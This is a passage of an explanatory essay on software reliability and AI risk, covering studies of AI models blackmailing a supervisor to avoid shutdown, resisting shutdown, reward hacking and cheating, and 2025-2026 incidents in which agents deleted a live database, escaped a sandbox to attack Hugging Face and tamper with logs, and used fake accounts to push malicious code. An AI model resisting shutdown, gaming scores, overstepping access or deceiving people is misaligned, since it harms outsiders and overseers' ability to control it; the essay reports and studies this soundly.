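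He did not think proving software correct could make up for this. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a specification. Even if engineers proved that the software met its specification, the specification could be wrong or incomplete.

His objection about size is much weaker now. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. Proof can also save money. The National Research Council reports that Lockheed cut the cost of its formal aviation tests by 80 percent by using a programming language designed for mathematical analysis. The council argues that conventional methods are cheaper when software needs only modest reliability, but that their cost rises much faster as requirements tighten.

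The objection about specifications still holds. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems whose developers had proved important parts correct, and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in the specifications, the tools used for the proofs, and the places where the proved code interacted with ordinary software. The proofs held, but only for the parts they covered and under the assumptions they relied on.

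The National Research Council describes a fatal case in which a specification left out a safety rule. An American soldier in Afghanistan used a satellite navigation device to set the coordinates for an air strike, then changed its battery because the warning light was on. The device was designed to reset its coordinates to its own location after a battery change. The soldier pressed "Fire", and three soldiers reportedly died. A proof that the device followed its design would have succeeded, because the design didn't require the target to be a safe distance away. Somebody had to think of that rule before anyone could prove that the device obeyed it.

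### What changes when AI writes the code

Parnas also discussed "automatic programming", in which a person writes a specification and a computer produces the program. He considered the phrase a euphemism for programming in a more convenient language, and did not expect the technique to become practical for systems like missile defence. People can now describe a program in ordinary English and have an AI model write it, which goes well beyond what he expected. His observation that people make mistakes in specifications, just as they do in programs, has held up better.

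AI models write a large and growing share of new code. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In April 2025 Microsoft's Satya Nadella put the share at 20 to 30 percent for some of his company's projects. Both figures are now old, and they were never precise, because a company can count every line that a programmer accepts from an autocomplete tool or only entire programs written by a model.

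*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, an early study of AI-written code by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, tested GitHub's Copilot on 89 programming tasks chosen because a careless solution would be insecure. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 similar tasks and found security flaws in 45 percent of the results. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was not noticeably more secure.

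These tests chose tasks where mistakes were likely, so the results do not mean that 45 percent of all AI-written code is insecure. They are also weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Judging models also requires comparing them with people, who leave out checks too. In a 2023 experiment, *Lost at C*, Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a program, some with an AI assistant. The students with the assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate at most 10 percent higher than those without it.

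Parnas returned to AI in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), where he objected to what he called heuristic programs, which follow rules of thumb and do not always get the right answer. People can use rules of thumb fairly safely because most people will notice when a rule tells them to do something stupid, whereas a computer will do it anyway. He was especially worried about programs that almost always work, because people come to depend on them and may not notice when they fail. In a later exchange with a reader, *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, he added that he was worried about untrustworthy programs and did not share the fear that AI would make humans superfluous.

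He did allow heuristics in two situations. A program can use them to choose among several acceptable answers, or to speed up a search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none. This suggests a fairly safe way to use AI in programming. If a model writes a program and a reliable checker accepts only programs that meet a specification, a bad guess wastes some time but does no harm. Releasing a program the model wrote just because it passed a few tests is much riskier, particularly if the same model wrote the tests.

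Knight and Leveson's students made related mistakes even though they were different people at two universities. Copies of one model have the same training, so there is even less reason to expect their mistakes to be independent. If a model tends to leave out a certain check, that check could be missing from thousands of unrelated products.

### The flood of patches in 2026

AI has also become very good at finding faults in existing software. A column in the Observer (2026) reports that Microsoft's November 2026 security release fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 in November 2025. According to the column, the security company VulnCheck has counted more than 100,000 published vulnerabilities across all software this year, more than double last year's total, and VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI. In The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely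 behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Bressers says attackers are known to have used 1,363 (a little over 1 percent) of this year's vulnerabilities.

Most of these vulnerabilities were presumably in the software already, so the jump shows how many faults earlier testing had missed, not that software suddenly became worse. Finding them should make software safer in the long run, because companies can fix the faults they know about.

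In the short run, each fix changes the software and can break something. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that each fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious problem, independently of the others. The chance of at least one problem is then about 6 percent with 63 fixes and about 71 percent with 1,235. This is why a process that worked well last year might not work now. Companies also have less time for testing. The security executive Yuval Itzchakov told The Business Times that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without a full round of tests.

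American officials have suggested that software patches caused some of November's outages. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed a patch for the outage of the National Security Agency's classified network on 17 November, but told a congressional committee that there was so far no sign that the outages were related.

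The evidence for the larger outages is weak. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect that was already months old. The Transportation Department blamed the air traffic failure on a router that a contractor installed while replacing copper lines with fibre, as part of a modernisation project rather than an emergency patch. The Observer columnist, who has no inside knowledge of the incidents, thinks overworked staff played a part in some of them. This is still a guess, but it is plausible because the people who install security fixes are often also busy with older projects and new AI systems.

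The practical answer for most companies is to prioritize patches by urgency. Attackers are known to use only about 1 percent of vulnerabilities, so a company could fix those quickly, release patches for the rest in stages, and set different deadlines for a payment system and an internal reporting tool. This will not always work, because attackers may start using a vulnerability within days of its publication.

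### Whether "human-written software" is still the right category

People had written nearly all of the mediocre programs Marcus warned about in 2014. Today an engineer may describe a feature, a model may write it, another model may review it, and a conventional program may send it to millions of computers. A missing input check affects customers in much the same way whether a person or a model left it out. Marcus's argument was about what a program has the power to do and whether anyone has checked it, so it applies to AI-written code with little change. "Software without adequate safeguards" therefore describes the danger better than "human-written software".

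However, MacKenzie, Alemzadeh, Yuan and Gunawi all studied failures from a time when people wrote the code. Models may make different mistakes in different proportions, so this evidence may apply less well to the code they write. Testing also relies on a program behaving the same way during a test as it does afterwards. If a human programmer forgets a check, it is missing in both cases. But if an AI system can recognise a test and behaves differently because of it, even 342,000 years of failure-free testing would not show that it is safe.

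## Experiments on whether AI systems act against their operators

Arguments about a takeover depend partly on what AI systems would do if they had a chance to defy their operators. Researchers now create such chances in simulations and count how often models take them.

An experiment can measure a system's ability, meaning what it can do when asked, or its tendency, meaning what it does unasked when it has the opportunity. A locksmith, for example, can break into most of the houses on a street but usually has no tendency to do so. To test ability, researchers set a hard task, provide plenty of time and computing power, and record how far the system gets. To test tendency, they set an ordinary task that leaves the system some way to misbehave, and record how often it does.

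Neither result measures takeover risk, because a takeover would require both ability and tendency, as well as access to important systems and defences that fail. The rate from a tendency test also applies only to the situation in the test. Estimating how often a model will misbehave in real use requires knowing how often it meets such situations, and *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can interrupt AI agents, notes that nobody has those figures. They matter because a model that cheats 0.8 percent of the time and has a hundred chances a day may do more harm than one that blackmails people in 96 percent of test runs but never meets that situation in real use.

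### Blackmail in a fictional company

The 96 percent comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in June 2025. They gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. Thorstad (2026) recounts the best-known scenario in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Claude 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

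Lynch's team ran the scenario 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 runs each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Nobody had told the models to do this. Adding instructions against such behavior made blackmail less common but did not stop it, so a missing prohibition cannot fully explain the results.

But the researchers had given the models a goal that the shutdown would frustrate, put the damaging secret in the same inbox, and left them few other ways to avoid being replaced. A scenario like this can show whether a behaviour is possible, but it provides very little evidence of how common the behaviour is. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

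### The dispute over shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and went on to later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

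This could mean that the models have their own aim, to keep running. It could also mean that the researchers gave them conflicting instructions, to finish the maths and to accept the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. In that case, the problem is much more like that of the self-driving taxi whose passenger forgot to mention the speed limit.

Palisade tested this by adding an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the researchers said that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent only when they said that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

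Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports almost the opposite for Grok 4, a rise from 93 to 97 percent under more stringent instructions. The difference probably comes from where the researchers put the instruction. *The Law of Stop* notes that models resisted more when Palisade moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. That is odd, because developers generally want models to give the system prompt more weight. Palisade considered ambiguity and survival behaviour as explanations but thought they couldn't account for everything.

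In reply, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. The test used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even if the model only paused to save its work.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
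|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The explanation of how to comply mattered. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, and the researchers' measure counted that as a failure. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. In the researchers' setup, Palisade's wording worked less well than their own.

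BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week project by a course participant, reproduced both sides' results on a small scale. With Palisade's instructions, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent in Palisade's larger sample. With wording based on Google DeepMind's, it never resisted. As with software tests that find no failures, 100 runs without resistance suggest only that the rate is below about 3 percent, and 1,000 such runs would lower that limit to about 0.3 percent.

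Google DeepMind concluded that the test was better evidence of accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, than of a model pursuing its own agenda. A reader objected in the comments that a model may well infer that a shutdown would interfere with its task but, for now, give more weight to explicit instructions. He added that developers can patch each bad behaviour with another instruction, but will not think of them all. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about a single assigned task is enough to explain the results, without a general drive for self-preservation.

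I would not expect more runs of the maths test to settle this.

Both accounts fit the data, and neither requires a survival instinct. Even without one, Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi would avoid being switched off. The Google DeepMind results are therefore good evidence against an innate survival instinct, but much weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument. They also show that a clear rule about priorities is an effective safeguard in this setting, at least when someone has foreseen the conflict.

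### Shutdown requests in more ordinary work

A larger study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), used less artificial situations. It inserted requests to stop into records of agents' work and recorded 63,000 responses from seven models. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their real operator.

Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on the command-line tasks. Models that failed to comply usually kept working or asked for a delay, which is much milder than sabotaging a shutdown mechanism.

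In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks was 47.5 percent, and Claude Fable 5's was 23 percent instead of zero. Refusing to stop can be sensible when an agent doesn't know who is asking, because an agent that stops for anyone is easy to disrupt. When Biyani and colleagues planted fake stop requests in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

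Much of the resistance therefore disappeared when the researchers supplied an ordinary safeguard, a way to check who was giving the order. Some remained, and in the recorded developer sessions about 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. Such a delay would be harmless in most offices, but an operator in an emergency needs the agent to stop anyway.

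### Cheating on tasks

Models also act against their operators' wishes when nobody is trying to switch them off. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. One of the tracker's tests measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

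iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports widely varying rates across 25 scenarios: 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers' choices in training probably explain a good deal of the spread. Contrived scenarios might inflate every model's rate, but they would not easily explain such large differences between models. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, but says it pays for the public ones itself and controls what they report.

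Even the lowest rate is not negligible. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that the target should be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 100 independent chances, each as tempting as those in the test, the probability that it would cheat at least once would be:

- 1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55, or 55 percent

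Ordinary work may offer fewer temptations than a test designed around them, so this illustration is not a forecast. Another benchmark, CheatBench from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, found higher rates of cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the best result, and 78 percent for Grok. The two benchmarks give roughly similar rankings of the models by honesty but different rates of cheating.

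Clear instructions help less against cheating than they did with shutdown. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes works. But Rogero (2026), *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, describes a 2025 experiment by the evaluator METR in which asking a model not to cheat made almost no difference. *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, inspired by Anthropic's blackmail study, put four models under pressure in 24 versions of a simple programming task. When the task was impossible, the models often cheated despite instructions not to, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

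A missing instruction can't explain those cases, but a missing check may explain why the cheating succeeded. Rogero reports broad agreement that tests with fewer loopholes reduce cheating. But more capable models find more loopholes, so engineers have to keep improving the checks.

### Teams of agents

AI agents that behave well on their own can do worse when they work together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

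The researchers had made these goals incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people:

- 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and overspending. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. But the gap did not always widen with capability. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

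Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to try the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents, although the evidence was weaker for the news task. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, which was first studied in human bystanders who failed to help in emergencies.

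Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system often did, and combining this with a written safety specification was the most reliable arrangement. The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is debatable when the instructions contain two incompatible goals. Still, it is a good example of harm without any hostile aim, since someone divided a job into eight parts and made nobody responsible for the result.

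### Whether AI systems can improve AI

Good's intelligence explosion depends on how well machines can do AI research. Over the past year, many tests have found agents making progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The article argues that these tests are too narrow to justify some people's inference that self-improving AI is close. It concludes from two early case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended research.

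Agents can also make progress on a measurable target without having new ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Some came much closer than others to the human record, but none found a fundamentally new method.

There is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, though people remained central to the work. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from the company's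 own AI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for the 80 percent figure, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

These results are compatible because research involves more than inventing methods. Suppose researchers spend half their time on engineering and half on deciding what to try. If AI did all the engineering instantly, research would go twice as fast, even if the AI produced no good ideas. Research could speed up further only if AI also took over some of the deciding.

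The case studies and the training contest therefore suggest that agents still need people for the more open-ended parts of research. They don't show that later models will, and Rodriguez notes that Anthropic already has three internal models better than any public one. A model may also fail an ability test because the researchers didn't find the best way to use it. Even rapid self-improvement wouldn't show whether the resulting systems would act against their operators, although it would leave people less time to find out.

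### Contrived scenarios and models that recognise tests

Critics of the tendency tests object that the scenarios are contrived, since few companies will ever give an agent a goal, a threat of replacement and an executive's secret all at once. The usual defence compares the tests to car crash tests, which also use conditions that few drivers meet. The comparison is imperfect because a car obeys the same physics in a laboratory as on a road, whereas a model's behaviour depends on how it interprets its situation.

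A related objection is that the models are playing a role. They have learned from a great deal of fiction about rebellious machines, and blackmail is an obvious next step in a story with a secret affair and a 5 pm deadline. This may be true, but a model playing a role would still send real threats if it had a real email account. The distinction matters more for predicting how a model will act in other situations. A model that is following the cues of a story should behave well when those cues are absent, while one that is pursuing a goal may look for opportunities that the experimenters did not create.

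Models also often suspect that they are being tested, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in a third of the runs in which it failed to comply at once, and in 89 percent of the rarer failures that followed an advance warning. This suspicion may have made the model more likely to resist. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. Those runs may have differed in other ways, however, and when the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident of its own, telling the model that its target was real did not reduce the attacks.

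Making tests more realistic is better than arguing about the direction of the bias. Biyani and colleagues made tests from real developers' sessions, which external judges found harder to recognise as tests than those made from benchmarks. Three of the seven models still failed to comply in some of these tests, while the other four always complied. There is also evidence of cheating in real use, but nothing comparable for blackmail. Rogero cites an analysis of recorded coding sessions in which agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. The analysis found severe cases in nearly 2 percent of sessions.

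Thorstad raises the harder problem that a model that ignores a shutdown to finish some maths, which was all that was at stake in Palisade's test, might still accept one to prevent a catastrophe. Researchers could write a scenario in which millions of lives depend on the shutdown, but the more dramatic the scenario, the more easily a model can recognise it as fiction.

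## AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

AI agents have acted against real people and companies, not only in laboratory scenarios that critics can call contrived. In July 2025, an agent deleted a customer's live database. A year later, hundreds of agents broke into the servers of an AI company, and another agent tried to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code. In each case, an ordinary safeguard was missing, switched off or too weak, so people on both sides of the dispute cite these incidents as evidence.

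### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells a service in which customers describe a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the service to build an application that stored business contacts. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

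Lemkin described the episode in posts on X. He wrote that the agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, although he had repeatedly told it not to invent data. After the deletion, the agent told him he could not recover the records. He recovered them anyway, so the lasting harm was small.

The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked" when a query returned nothing. Language models produce plausible explanations whether or not they are accurate, so this is poor evidence about the cause. It is much clearer that nothing enforced the freeze, which existed only as words in a conversation while the agent still had permission to change the live database. Knight Capital's $2 million limit had the same weakness, since it was not connected to anything that could stop an order.

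Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of what followed.

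According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had started getting around this isolation during training in May. They left each other notes on a shared server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, and they used the same server to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity made the server fail in early July, the leaders who handled the failure did not know about the notes or understand their significance. They closed the routes they knew of and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

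METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

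The agents seem to have misunderstood how OpenAI was scoring them. Some had read the published description of ExploitGym, which says that a correct flag counts only if the agent found it through the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check this. Many of the agents already had the right flag but went on attacking another company for several days, which could not have raised their scores.

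The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained access to the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data to a public page. From 13 July they turned to OpenAI's network, where they eventually took full control of a group of research computers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

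Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and went back to their own work. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face had nothing to do with its task, but continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, treating the message as if it were permission from a person.

OpenAI had not applied several of its usual protections to these tests. Its public products come with standing instructions, filters and a second model that reviews risky actions. In a later test, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the production version of ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Even that might not have been enough with so many agents. If 700 out of 1,200 attacked without the protections, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and one agent could share its discoveries with all the others. This is only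 a rough illustration, because the later test did not reproduce the whole incident.

OpenAI had also not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident, and misconduct is easier to detect when it is already known. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that the company had already missed or failed to act on several warnings.

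According to the METR text reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days to check the company's account, focusing mostly on the week of the main attack. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

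### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own testing on 28 July 2026. In 122 runs with seven models, it had asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations on the live internet during 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 17 actions came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

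In the worst run, Mythos 5 used deception that nobody had asked for. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake accounts to press one of them to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people, and one agent left public notes that later agents used to take over its accounts.

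These agents did not have to break out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses of the models, in order to measure the most they could do. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, which had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well.

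In some runs, a mistake in the task's instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents misbehaved in other runs even though they had everything they needed.

AISI's general security monitoring eventually detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They investigated and found no resulting harm. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment. AISI conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

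Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this at AISI. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet.

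Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Yet when they asked it separately, after about four additions it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction, which AISI had originally left out, would therefore probably have helped a great deal, but it could not be relied on. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. The instruction might also work better at the start of the task, where developers usually put such rules.

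Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which made it acceptable to continue. A merely careless reasoner would sometimes make mistakes in the other direction. This evidence comes from what the model wrote, and nobody can verify that this reflects what caused its behaviour.

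Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models under similar conditions. The missing safeguards cannot explain this difference, because all four models faced much the same situation.

AISI's researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in 1 percent of runs or less.

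Those four include all the Anthropic models newer than Mythos 5. They may be better behaved, but they also mentioned much more often that someone might be testing their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2 percent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 percent of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

### Engineering failures or a warning

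The editorial in The Korea Times, Michael Hiltzik's column in the L.A. Times and the writer Gyges (November 2026) all describe such incidents as failures of engineering and oversight that known practice would prevent. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, argues that companies should take the incident seriously, though not for the reasons OpenAI gave. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, similarly alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

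The organisations' own accounts provide much of the evidence. Replit let an agent change live data during a freeze, OpenAI left its monitors off, and AISI wrote that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. The remedies are familiar and include separate databases, tighter control of internet access and someone with clear authority to stop a run. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

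OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", evidence that without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Anthropic called its own model's fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

The best argument for treating the incidents as a warning is that no conventional program would have acted this way. Knight Capital's old trading code did enormous damage, but it would not have looked for another way to trade if the engineers had removed it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, regained internet access the day the company finished rebuilding its server. Carlsmith drew this distinction when he contrasted a nuclear leak with a system that works against the people trying to contain it, although OpenAI's agents were trying to get a good test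 score.

Known practice may also not have been enough. OpenAI and AISI both employ security specialists. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. As agents improve, a safeguard that was adequate a year earlier may become inadequate, even if it hasn't changed.

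A defender of the engineering reading can reply that good security practice never relies on a single barrier, because any barrier may have unknown flaws. This reply is fair in OpenAI's case, since the company had left its other barriers switched off.

Commercial interests don't clearly favour either reading. An AI company can advertise its model's capability by calling it dangerous, or protect the model's reputation by blaming a faulty test. Anthropic's statements have supported both readings. On 30 July it reported that its models had hacked three organisations during tests run with an outside company, and at first it called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, according to Forkast. There was a good case for that description, since Anthropic says the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them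 to the real internet. But according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's later analysis also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

The two readings are compatible. A company can be to blame for missing safeguards, but the public still needs to know that the agent itself was dangerous. California's case may need both readings, because it is easier to argue that an attack was foreseeable if the company had already seen its agents evading restrictions, as one of OpenAI's teams had in May.

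### Two questions to ask of each incident

An AI agent incident is much like the software accidents of the past forty years if the missing safeguard would have stopped it and a less capable program could have caused it. If neither is true, the incident supports the fear that ordinary engineering will not be enough.

The Replit agent could not have deleted the live database if it had lacked permission to change it, and a short script with the wrong address in it can wipe a database just as thoroughly. Separate databases would not have prevented the invented people or the false statement about recovery. A conventional program would not have produced them, though chatbots much weaker than today's also make things up.

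The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face from their sandboxes if the sandboxes had not been connected, even indirectly, to a machine with internet access. Removing that connection would have made the tests less convenient, since the agents needed the package server to install software. Monitoring might have stopped the agents, depending on how quickly someone would have responded.

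A less capable program could not have done the same thing. Since the 1980s, people have written self-spreading programs that broke into thousands of computers, but a person chose the targets and supplied the method. Here the agents found new flaws, divided up the work and changed their plans when something failed. It is unknown how much less capable a model could be and still do this, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, reproduced part of the attack.

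Blocking Mythos 5's internet access would have stopped the attack on the maintainer, but an instruction would not always have done so. It is again uncertain whether monitoring would have worked. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in the company's own earlier incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

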